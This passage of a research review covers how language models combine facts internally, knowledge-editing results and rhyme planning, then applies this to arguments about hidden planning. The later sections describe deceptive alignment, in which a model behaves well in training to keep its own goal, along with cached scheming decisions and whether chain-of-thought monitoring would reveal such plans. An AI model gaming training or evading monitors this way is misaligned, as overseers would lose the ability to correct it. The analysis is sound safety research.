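Effects were smaller for questions that went from a product to its maker and then to the maker's headquarters or chief executive, but they were still larger when the maker had been visible than when it hadn't. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mostly made the model give the other question's final answer, which isn't evidence of composition. The strongest causal evidence therefore comes from translating opposites, which is only loosely comparable to looking up two facts.

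### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate steps in newer and larger models. They read hidden states with the Jacobian lens, which, unlike the logit lens, allows for differences in how layers represent things. It first measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer l affects the last layer, at the same position t and at later positions t′, and averages this over a thousand ordinary prompts:

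J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, last layer)/∂h(t, l)

p(token) = softmax(LayerNorm(J(l) · h) · U)

If J(l) left the hidden state unchanged, the second line would be the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts captures what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to output, now or later, rather than its effect on a single prompt. The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden state. The researchers call the part of a hidden state that a few of these directions can describe its J-space. They compare its role to that of the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where many processes share a small set of contents.

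One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the hidden state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-hop prompts, this kind of swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models came out about a year after the Haiku model in the Dallas study.

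The direction for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without any second lookup. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only because it carried part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent. This comparison addresses the objection to Merin's experiment more directly than the Dallas study could.

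They also built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, and the remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The figure for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. A classifier trained on whole hidden states could therefore rely mostly on information that the model doesn't use for the second hop.

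The intermediate results of longer chains can also appear in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled to 100 layers), and finally the answer, 49. Patching confirmed that each value mattered at about the depth where it appeared. Liu and colleagues failed to find this kind of sequence in Llama's four-hop questions, though arithmetic on numbers in the prompt doesn't require recalling facts about people or places.

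Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed, but its scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell heavily. Some of the drop in two-hop accuracy may therefore come from weaker recall rather than from a failure to compose facts.

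The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it would struggle with a multi-token bridge entity such as John Lennon. It also worked unevenly in a related test with one-step questions, where the researchers swapped a country, month, animal or number named in the prompt. The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, most reliably for countries and poorly for numbers. Models may compute with small numbers in some other way, or may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

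In another experiment, a model represented a concept but used it only for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about as visible in the hidden states in both cases, so the task determined whether the model relied on it.

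### How much each route contributes

If a model can use both composition and a shortcut for the same question, its answer may not come from just one of them. This can make swap tests misleading. Suppose that the Texas route adds 4 to the model's score for Austin, the direct link adds 3, and Sacramento starts at 0. Replacing Texas with California moves the 4 to Sacramento, which then wins by 4 to 3. If the Texas route instead added 3 and the direct link added 4, Austin would still win by 4 to 3 after the swap. The swap would seem to have failed, although the Texas route had supplied 43 per cent of Austin's original score.

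The number of answers that changed therefore doesn't measure how often the model composed the facts. The 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 includes questions on which a shortcut may also have been active, and the other 30 per cent may include questions on which the model composed the facts but the swap was too weak to change the answer. The size of the change in each answer's score is more informative than whether the top answer changed.

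Removing a route can also mislead. Without the Texas route in the first version of the example, Austin still outscores Sacramento 3 to 0 and gets 95 per cent of the probability shared between them. Without the direct link, it gets 98 per cent. An experimenter who removed one route at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither was needed.

Arora and colleagues use two measures that could help here. Let m be the model's preference for one answer over another, such as Austin over Sacramento. For a route C,

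faithfulness = [m(only C active) − m(nothing active)] ÷ [m(whole model) − m(nothing active)]

completeness = [m(everything except C) − m(nothing active)] ÷ [m(whole model) − m(nothing active)]

"Inactive" here means set to its average value over a set of prompts. A route that produces the whole effect has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the example, the Texas route has a faithfulness of 4/7 (0.57) and a completeness of 3/7 (0.43). Contributions in real networks don't simply add, so the two values need not sum to 1. If they sum to well over 1, the routes can partly replace each other, and if they sum to well under 1, each depends on the other. Arora and colleagues took both measures from earlier work and used them on subject-verb agreement, but the same calculation would apply to two-hop questions once researchers had identified the parts of each route.

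The Dallas question also shows how a filtered test such as SOCRATES can miss real composition. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so the filter would almost certainly discard the question, even though Haiku answers it at least partly by identifying Texas as an intermediate step.

The balance between routes probably depends on how often the names appear together in training text, though neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this. One could repeat the Dallas prompt with Texan towns that are seldom mentioned alongside Austin. The direct link should be weaker for more obscure towns, so a weaker push towards California should be enough to produce "Sacramento". If every town required the same push, frequent co-occurrence would be a poor explanation of the shortcut.

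## Editing one fact and checking whether the conclusion changes

Editing a stored fact tests for composition much as swapping a hidden state does, but it changes the weights. For example, a researcher might edit a model to name Kurt Cobain as the performer of "Imagine". When asked for the performer's spouse, the edited model should answer "Courtney Love" if it makes two lookups, but still answer "Yoko Ono" if it uses a shortcut.

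The model can also keep giving the old answer without using a shortcut. It may combine two facts and still output "Yoko Ono" if it retrieves one of them from layers that the edit didn't reach. Editing each fact separately helps distinguish these cases. The last column below covers the case where the researcher changes John Lennon's wife to Marie Curie and leaves the performer unchanged.

| How the model answers | Performer changed to Cobain | Lennon's wife changed to Curie |
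|---|---|---|
| Two lookups, and the edit reaches both | Courtney Love | Marie Curie |
| Two lookups, but the edit reaches only early layers | Courtney Love | Yoko Ono |
| Shortcut | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |

### What an edit changes

Locate-then-edit methods first find the layers that seem to hold a fact, then change the MLP weights there. The method of Meng and colleagues, called ROME, changes one layer, while its successors MEMIT and PMET spread the change over several. To connect "Imagine" with Cobain, such a method records the key k, which is the activity inside the MLP at the last token of "Imagine". It then searches for a value v* that makes the model complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "Kurt Cobain". Finally, it replaces the MLP's second matrix W with the matrix W′ that minimises

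λ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W′k − v*‖²

K₀ contains the keys of many other facts. The first term penalises changes to those facts, the second makes the matrix return the new value for k, and λ sets the balance between them. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this procedure to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

The new entry has an effect only when a hidden state at an edited layer produces a key close to k. A question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" contains the song's title, so it should trigger an edit to the performer. An edit to Lennon's marriage takes its key from the tokens of his name, which the question doesn't contain. If the model first represents Lennon at layer 15, after the edited layers have run, a later layer that also stores the old fact can still supply "Yoko Ono".

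### How far accuracy falls

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, the set of questions that most of this work uses. They drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept those whose facts GPT-J could recall individually, and changed one or more facts in each chain. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of every question, and a model got credit if it answered any of them correctly. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question asks where the employer of the film's creator has its headquarters, so the right answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing.

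The table shows the results for GPT-J, in per cent. MEND is a method that trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Full question, direct | Full question, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
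| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The gap between recalling edited facts and answering multi-hop questions that depend on them was even larger when the edits reflected real changes, such as a new British prime minister. After ROME or MEMIT edits, GPT-J recalled all the new facts, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 34.3 to 0.3 per cent.

The last column of the table suggests that latent reasoning isn't the only problem. When the model writes out the bridge entity, a direct link to the answer should matter less, and if the next fact was edited, the written name should lead the model to recall the new version. But accuracy recovered to only half its original level with ROME and less than a third with MEMIT, so editing may also damage the model's ability to reason in writing. The questions were not too hard for GPT-J, which scored 38.9 per cent when Zhong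 and colleagues left its weights unchanged, kept the new facts in an external memory, and had it answer one part of the question at a time while checking that memory.

### Old answers as a sign of shortcuts

Ju and colleagues used 3,000 of these questions to find out why edited versions of GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B failed. They first set aside cases in which the model couldn't recall all the individual facts after editing. In the rest, they attributed a failure to a shortcut if the model still gave the old answer to the full question. They conclude that shortcuts cause about 20 per cent of failures. However, the percentages behind this figure, which range from 15 to 24 depending on the model and method, appear to be shares of all the edited cases rather than of the failures. They include any case where at least one of the three wordings produced the old answer. As shares of the cases in which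 the model recalled all the individual facts, the percentages are between 24 and 37.

Models gave the old answer more often when the head and answer entities frequently appeared together in Wikipedia, as would be expected if they had learned a direct link between the two. Twitter and the United States, for example, appear together more than 35,000 times, so a model could guess the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without identifying that person. But frequent pairs also tend to involve well-known facts, which the model may store in more places, making it easier for an edit to miss some of them.

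Another result fits the shortcut explanation less well. On questions whose entities appeared together more than ten times, the models gave the old answer more often than they did across the whole set, but they also gave the correct new answer more often. For GPT-J edited with ROME, old answers rose from 14.6 to 18.8 per cent of cases, and correct new answers rose from 8.9 to 13.7 per cent. If shortcuts were the main obstacle to using an edit, correct new answers should have become less common.

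Ju and colleagues also looked for the shortcuts in individual MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer rose as they raised its activity from zero to its normal level. In GPT-J, only about 3 per cent of the neurons that mattered for the single facts also mattered for the full question. The overlap was slightly smaller for entities that often appeared together (2.9 against 3.4 per cent), which is at best weak evidence of a separate route.

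They then zeroed the neurons that mattered for all three wordings of a full question. This reduced old answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in LLaMA-2 and by 0.5 to 4 points in GPT-J. Correct new answers barely changed, with effects between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 2.7. If a shortcut had been hiding a working pair of lookups, removing it should have revealed many more correct answers. In LLaMA-2, other mistakes mostly replaced the old answers. The neurons may also promote a particular answer, such as "Asia", however the model reaches it, including through an unedited copy of the second fact. Zeroing neurons found with unrelated questions that have the same answer would help to check this.

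### Removing the first relation from the question

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, changed the prompt instead of the weights. They removed the words for the first relation from two-hop questions, such as "the home country of" in "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is". GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still answer some of these questions. This result fits a shortcut that links Mugler directly to the currency. It also fits two lookups, because the weights still hold the fact that Mugler came from France, and a model could retrieve France whenever it reads his name and then look up the currency. The effect was much weaker in a model with further alignment training.

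Yao, Zhang and colleagues also cut connections one at a time to find which attention heads and MLPs each prompt needed. The full question used 83 per cent of the components needed for the first fact and 70 per cent of those needed for the second. This is far more than the overlap in neurons, but these models have only a few hundred heads and MLPs, so unrelated tasks may share many of them. The overlap was similar, at 71 per cent, for a merged relation, such as "mother tongue" in place of "language of the home country". Shared components therefore don't show whether the model made two lookups or used one memorised relation.

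Their editing experiment produced a failure that neither explanation predicts. After they changed Mugler's home country to China, the model answered "China" when asked for that country's currency or its capital. An attention head that had extracted the second-hop answer before the edit now extracted "China". The equivalent error in the running example would be naming Kurt Cobain as the performer's spouse. One likely reason is that the edit inserts a value chosen to make the model output the new name as its next word, and this value can outweigh the rest of the question.

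### Whether the edited fact comes first or second

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison that distinguishes edits that fail because of shortcuts from edits that fail because they miss the right layers. They took two samples of about 300 two-hop questions and edited the first fact in one sample and the second fact in the other. Before editing, GPT-J gave the original answer to 51 per cent of questions in the first sample and 42 per cent in the second. After PMET edits, it gave the correct new answer to 64 per cent in the first sample but only 3 per cent in the second.

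If the model used a shortcut, it should keep giving the old answer after the edit in both samples. The difference between the samples instead matches the middle row of the first table, where the model makes two lookups but the edit reaches only early layers. The samples contain different questions, so the relations involved could explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap this large.

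The researchers also searched GPT-J for the second lookup. At the last token of the question, the logit lens showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity around layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the answer, while suppressing an unrelated word did not. These results agree with the late second hop that Biran and colleagues observed in other models, and they place the lookup well above the edited layers.

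They therefore added a second edit, to layers 16 to 20, using a two-hop prompt. To change Spain's capital to Hartford, for example, they also trained those layers on "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The next table shows direct-answer results, in per cent, for 3,000 *MQuAKE* questions of two to four hops, grouped by the position of the edited facts in the chain.

| Position of edits | Old answer, no edit | Old answer, early layers edited | Old answer, both edited | New answer, early layers edited | New answer, both edited |
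|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.4 | 23.6 | 20.2 | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| Middle | 35.9 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| End | 44.3 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 6.5 | 33.4 |

Editing the early layers removed more than a third of the old answers when the edited fact was at the start of the chain, but hardly any when it was at the end. Editing later layers as well removed many of the remaining old answers, and increased correct new answers fivefold for edits at the end of the chain. Across all questions, accuracy on the new answers rose from 11 to 23 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the original model on the old answers. So for edits at the end of the chain, many of the surviving old answers came from layers that the usual edit had missed.

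That explanation doesn't cover the 23.6 per cent of old answers that persisted after the first fact was edited, since those questions name the subject of the edited fact. Shortcuts explain these answers better, though some edits may have been too weak. The middle row doesn't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' account, because those facts are also later lookups and the second edit barely helped. The advantage of editing the first fact is also much smaller here (12.1 against 6.5 per cent) than in the two-hop samples.

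Training on two-hop prompts could teach the model a shortcut. On a smaller set of questions, the model gave the correct new answer 15.9 per cent of the time after the usual edit. Adding two-hop prompts in early layers gave 15.1 per cent, and adding single-fact prompts in later layers gave 17.7 per cent. Adding two-hop prompts in later layers raised the score to 28.4 per cent, so two-hop prompts are not enough on their own. But the published procedure doesn't mention excluding the test question's head entity from those prompts, so the model may have memorised some of the new combinations.

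*CaKE* (2025) gives further evidence that the depth of an edit matters. With ROME, accuracy was worse when the edited fact was the second hop than when it was the first, but the pattern was reversed with WISE, which acts in later layers. A shortcut from the head entity to the answer would not explain this reversal. We would expect it if the model uses early layers for the first fact and later ones for the second, as Feng and colleagues found when they froze parts of OLMo during fine-tuning. However, ROME and WISE differ in more than depth, so depth may not be the only cause of the reversal.

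### Whether a copy in the right layer is enough

If edits fail because they miss a later copy of the fact, writing the new fact into many layers might help. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes this, making separate ROME edits between layers 5 and 20 and loading them all into one model. In the smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues, using single-fact prompts to write the new fact into later layers too raised accuracy by less than two points, so adding copies may not be enough. The hidden state in a two-hop question may not have matched the new copy's key.

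*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) focuses on this mismatch, arguing that earlier methods, including that of Zhang and colleagues, change where the model writes the answer but not the form the bridge entity takes inside the network. Its own method trains the first fact so that the bridge entity arrives in a form the second lookup can read. In Qwen2.5, accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 when training aligned the bridge entity at layer 10, where the second lookup starts to read it, and 0.62 to 0.71 when training aligned it at the layer where the reading ends. After alignment at layer 10, the representation drifted out of alignment again by layer 24. An edited model can therefore recall both facts, have no shortcut available, and still fail to reach the new conclusion.

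## What the evidence means for arguments about hidden planning

Hidden planning is goal-directed reasoning over several steps that does not appear in a model's written output. Latent two-hop reasoning is a simpler, measurable process related to it. The form of hidden planning that safety researchers discuss most is deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this term for a hypothetical case in which a model has its own goal and behaves well in training only because training would otherwise change that goal.

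Their example is a robot on a small grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It makes two runs during training and three afterwards, and going to B once in training is enough for its goal to be replaced with the trainers' goal. If it goes to B on the first run, it reaches B once and then goes to A on every later run. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would go to A until training ended. Waiting is the better strategy whenever there is more than one run after training, however long training lasts.

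A model that reasoned its way to this behaviour would need roughly these steps:

1. It has a goal that extends beyond the current round of training.
2. Training changes models that score badly, and a changed model would no longer pursue this goal.
3. The threat of change will end at some point.
4. It will therefore achieve more of its goal by scoring well until then.
5. In the present task, scoring well means acting in a certain way.
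6. Nothing suggests that the threat has ended, so it should act that way now.

The conclusion that good behaviour benefits the model is the same for every task. But what counts as good behaviour, and whether the threat has ended, can vary between tasks, so the model would have to keep working them out.

### Whether a dangerous plan needs writing down

If models often fail to combine two facts without a chain of thought, they seem unlikely to complete the longer reasoning that hidden planning would require unless they write it down. Balesni and colleagues made this argument on the condition that models are fundamentally unable to reason latently, but their experiment with half-invented facts then ruled that out. The remaining claim is weaker and concerns how much latent reasoning models can do.

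Korbak and colleagues base the argument on the architecture instead. In a standard transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Models also learn from human writing to use words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues conclude that models must reason in text for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand this text by default.

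They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have often written things like "Let's hack" first, but it is unclear how often they needed to. Different training could remove the propensity, but the necessity would remain as long as the architecture and task difficulty stayed the same.

Two-hop scores are evidence about whether models need to write out their reasoning, but they may understate how well models can do dangerous reasoning without writing it out. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning would be about things like a flaw in a reward or the way developers test a model. The relevant facts might be in the prompt, or so prominent in the weights that the model recalls them easily, unlike trivia about singers. Detkov and colleagues found that recent models answer two-hop questions far more reliably when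 the prompt supplies the facts. An agent usually has instructions, files and test results in its prompt, so those higher scores are probably the better guide to what it can do.

The chain of reasoning in the list may also be shallower than it looks. A model could recall in parallel that training changes it and that training ends, as large models seem to do with two numbers they have to add, and assess the present task at the same time. By a rough count, that leaves perhaps two or three steps that depend on each other. Recent models sometimes complete chains of that length from memory, and usually do when the prompt contains the facts.

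Deciding to behave well is only a small part of a dangerous plan, however. A model that wanted to cause serious harm would also have to choose a course of action, anticipate obstacles and respond when something went wrong. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms probably require extended reasoning. Weak latent reasoning is therefore a more convincing argument against a model carrying out a complicated plan without visible reasoning than against it having a deceptive motive.

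A model can spread a long plan over many forward passes, since it makes about one pass for each token it writes. As with filler tokens, the hidden states from earlier passes add information but very little depth. Written words do add depth, and any text the model writes, including its final answer, can hold an intermediate result. Some of the useful steps may therefore appear outside the part labelled as reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that their argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, which may not include the part that would reveal a harmful aim.

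Greenblatt's tests suggest that latent reasoning is also improving, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as this ability grows. A looped transformer could loosen the depth limit they rely on, so their argument might stop holding from one generation of models to the next.

Written reasoning must also stay readable for people to find a plan in it. Korbak and colleagues warn that it could drift away from ordinary language as developers use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Rewarding only right answers does not favour clear writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Both measures are easy to use because a capable language model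 can score them from a prompt.

More trivia questions would do little to settle the argument about hidden planning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous capabilities models have without a chain of thought, so that developers could establish that single forward passes are not enough to cause a catastrophe. Balesni and colleagues recommend giving agents complete tasks while another model monitors their reasoning.

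The argument would be much stronger if capable agents could complete simulated harmful tasks only with written reasoning, and if this remained true as models improved. If an agent completed such a task without written reasoning, the argument would not hold for that task, even if the agent did very badly on two-hop questions.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Verse provides some of the most direct evidence of latent planning. To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

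Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" partway through.

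The researchers then tested whether the model used these features. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green" found in another poem. This changed the likely last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test, suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead.

They also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem about moonlight, the second line had ended with "the peaceful night". With "green" added, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

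This is planning in a fairly full sense, because the model represents the end of the line in advance and chooses earlier words to suit it. The plan also lasts beyond a single forward pass, since later passes use the information at the line break. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

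The plan also covers only one word, a few tokens ahead, to complete a rhyme that the prompt asked for. Getting from "grab it" to "rabbit" doesn't require a long series of dependent steps, so the result is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' claim that long reasoning has to pass through the text. But it does show that a model can prepare for later words without writing about them first.

### How planning varies with model size

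Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as doing latent planning only if it meets two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Predicting a later word from the hidden states isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict without planning.

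The first test required very little foresight. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest always chose the more common "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model produced "a" or "an", and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often produced the wrong article, but did much better when the researchers multiplied the activity of these features by five. These smaller models therefore had part of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably.

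When writing couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line, so the altered wording didn't make that rhyme any more likely. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning and retrieve the rhyming sound near the end. In a minority of couplets, the largest model appeared to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", for a particular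 word.

Two other studies intervened at the line break, where Haiku's planned words had appeared. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered models towards a different rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the hidden state with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme.

| Model | Study | Effect on the rhyme of intervening at the line break |
|---|---|---|
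| Llama 3.1 8B | Maar and colleagues | Steering does not work |
| Gemma 2 9B | Maar and colleagues | Steering works |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ma and Rui | New rhyme in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3 32B | Ma and Rui | Almost none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ma and Rui | Almost none |

Size alone can't explain these results, since the method worked in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and failed in a Llama model with 70 billion. The pattern may reflect differences in architecture or training, but five models are too few to identify the cause.

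Ma and Rui also trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the hidden states. In all three families, the largest models held more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the token after it, and the difference tended to grow with model size. On ordinary text, similar classifiers predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. Models therefore seem to encode information about a later word unusually early in couplets.

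But most of the models in Ma and Rui's study didn't use this information at the line break, and the last word of the first line continued to determine the rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, though, control passed from that word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer, since replacing only the information they carried from the rhyme word produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

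Changing the rhyme is a weaker test than Hanna and Ameisen's. A model whose hidden state recorded only "rhymes with night" could pass it, even if the model represented no particular word when it wrote the line. A test at the line break could also miss planning that uses the hidden state at the rhyme word. Gemma's result shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not whether it prepares the rest of the line.

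Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models were better at both forward and backward planning, and that forward planning developed first. They suggest that pretraining gives models little incentive to plan backward. If a model fails to choose "an" in preparation for "accountant", the training text still provides "an" before the model predicts the next word. Some forms of reinforcement learning make a model continue from its own mistakes, which could encourage more planning. If so, tests on Qwen-3 may understate how well models with more of that training can plan.

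### Whether shortcuts make a unified planner unlikely

Shortcuts suggest another reason to worry less about hidden planning. A network that relies on many separate stored associations and specialised mechanisms may have no planner inside it with one goal that all its behaviour serves.

The planning studies give this view some support. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing articles and completing couplets, and describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poetry task where Haiku had planned. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

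Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has a goal that is separate from its general machinery for achieving goals, so changing the goal would redirect the whole system. In a messy system, behaviour comes from many local heuristics, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with what he calls schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He puts the chance that ordinary training methods would produce one at about 25 per cent, assuming the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. He has some intuition that a schemer would need cleaner goal-directedness than a model that is simply helpful. It must behave well when that leads to power and be ready to stop when it doesn't, which a collection of fixed habits couldn't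 do.

But messy systems can still pursue goals. Carlsmith's main example is people, who rely heavily on habits and rules of thumb but can also reason about unfamiliar tasks and seek power. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, though those instincts could fail in another market. A model trained on many kinds of tasks may benefit from both heuristics and general reasoning.

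A model can have both a shortcut and a more general mechanism, as Haiku's two routes from Dallas to Austin show. Finding only the direct link would not have shown whether the other route existed.

Inferring a model's goals from its factual recall is an even larger step. We can't tell from a stored link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono whether other parts of the model's training have given it a stable aim. Chess players memorise openings and still plan their later moves, so stored answers in one part of a task are poor evidence about how the rest is done.

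A better test would be to find something that functions as a goal inside a model and change it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the planned rhyme. The patchwork view would be much less plausible if one change redirected the model's behaviour across many unrelated tasks and the model found suitable ways to pursue the new goal in each. The view would be stronger if every task needed a separate intervention, even in the most capable models.

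### When training has already stored the conclusion

A deceptive model might not need to work out why behaving well serves its goals each time it acts. Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning such a model needs into deciding to do well in training, checking whether it is time to act against its developers and, optionally, working against them before then. He suggests that the model could "cache" the decision to do well in training, storing it for later use. It might need to repeat the check, because the answer can change.

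Storing this conclusion would probably take very little capacity. "Do well in training" is the same for every task, so a model could store it once and use it everywhere, whereas the number of two-hop answers grows with every new combination of facts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that each small piece of information about what training rewards can improve a model's score, so training could also build up this knowledge gradually, without the model having to infer it.

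Working out the conclusion afresh might also take little computation. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers, each performing about ten small operations in sequence, which allows up to 10,000 steps. If deciding to do well in training took ten steps, it would use about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He calls this calculation "very initial and hazy".

A step of reasoning between facts may take many more layers. In LLaMA 2 7B, Biran and colleagues first decoded the answer about seven layers after the bridge entity, on average. At that rate, ten steps would take 70 layers, which is 7 per cent of Carlsmith's network but more than half of a 120-layer network, the size he cites as a rumour about GPT-4. Seven layers is only an illustrative figure from one small model, but if it is even roughly right, storing the conclusion would save a large model a lot of latent reasoning.

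Whether this still counts as planning depends on what else the model has stored. A stored conclusion resembles a memorised two-hop answer. If the model behaves well without consulting any goal, it isn't planning at that moment, even if earlier planning produced the habit. The difference would show when good behaviour stopped serving the original goal:

| What the model has stored | What it does when good behaviour no longer serves the goal | Reasoning needed at that point |
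|---|---|---|
| A habit of doing well in training | Continues to behave well | None |
| The habit, and a rule for abandoning it when certain signs appear | Changes only if it recognises one of those signs | Very little |
| The habit, its goal and the reasons connecting them | Can change even in an unfamiliar situation | Possibly several steps |

Carlsmith notes that training might preserve a stored conclusion while removing the goal that led to it. This would leave only the habit in the first row. The model might still pursue high scores in ways its developers dislike, but its good behavior would no longer serve a separate goal.

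The rule in the second row poses the biggest problem for the claim that dangerous plans must appear in writing, because recognising a familiar sign takes little reasoning. But the model would probably miss unfamiliar signs and sometimes respond to misleading ones. It is also unclear why ordinary training would produce such a rule. Acting on it during training would lower the model's score, and a rule that never took effect would not raise it. Someone could train the rule in deliberately, or it could be a side effect of something else the model learned.

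Only the model in the third row can reconsider its behaviour when circumstances change, which it seems fair to call planning. It is also the most likely to need written reasoning, because an unfamiliar situation requires conclusions it hasn't stored. How much it needs depends on how hard it is to tell that the threat of being changed has ended. Hubinger and colleagues say that telling this could take little extra computation compared with a complex task. Carlsmith thinks it could be difficult for models only somewhat more capable than people if developers monitor them closely and test them with false opportunities. He compares such a model to someone deciding when to break the law in a surveillance state whose police set traps.

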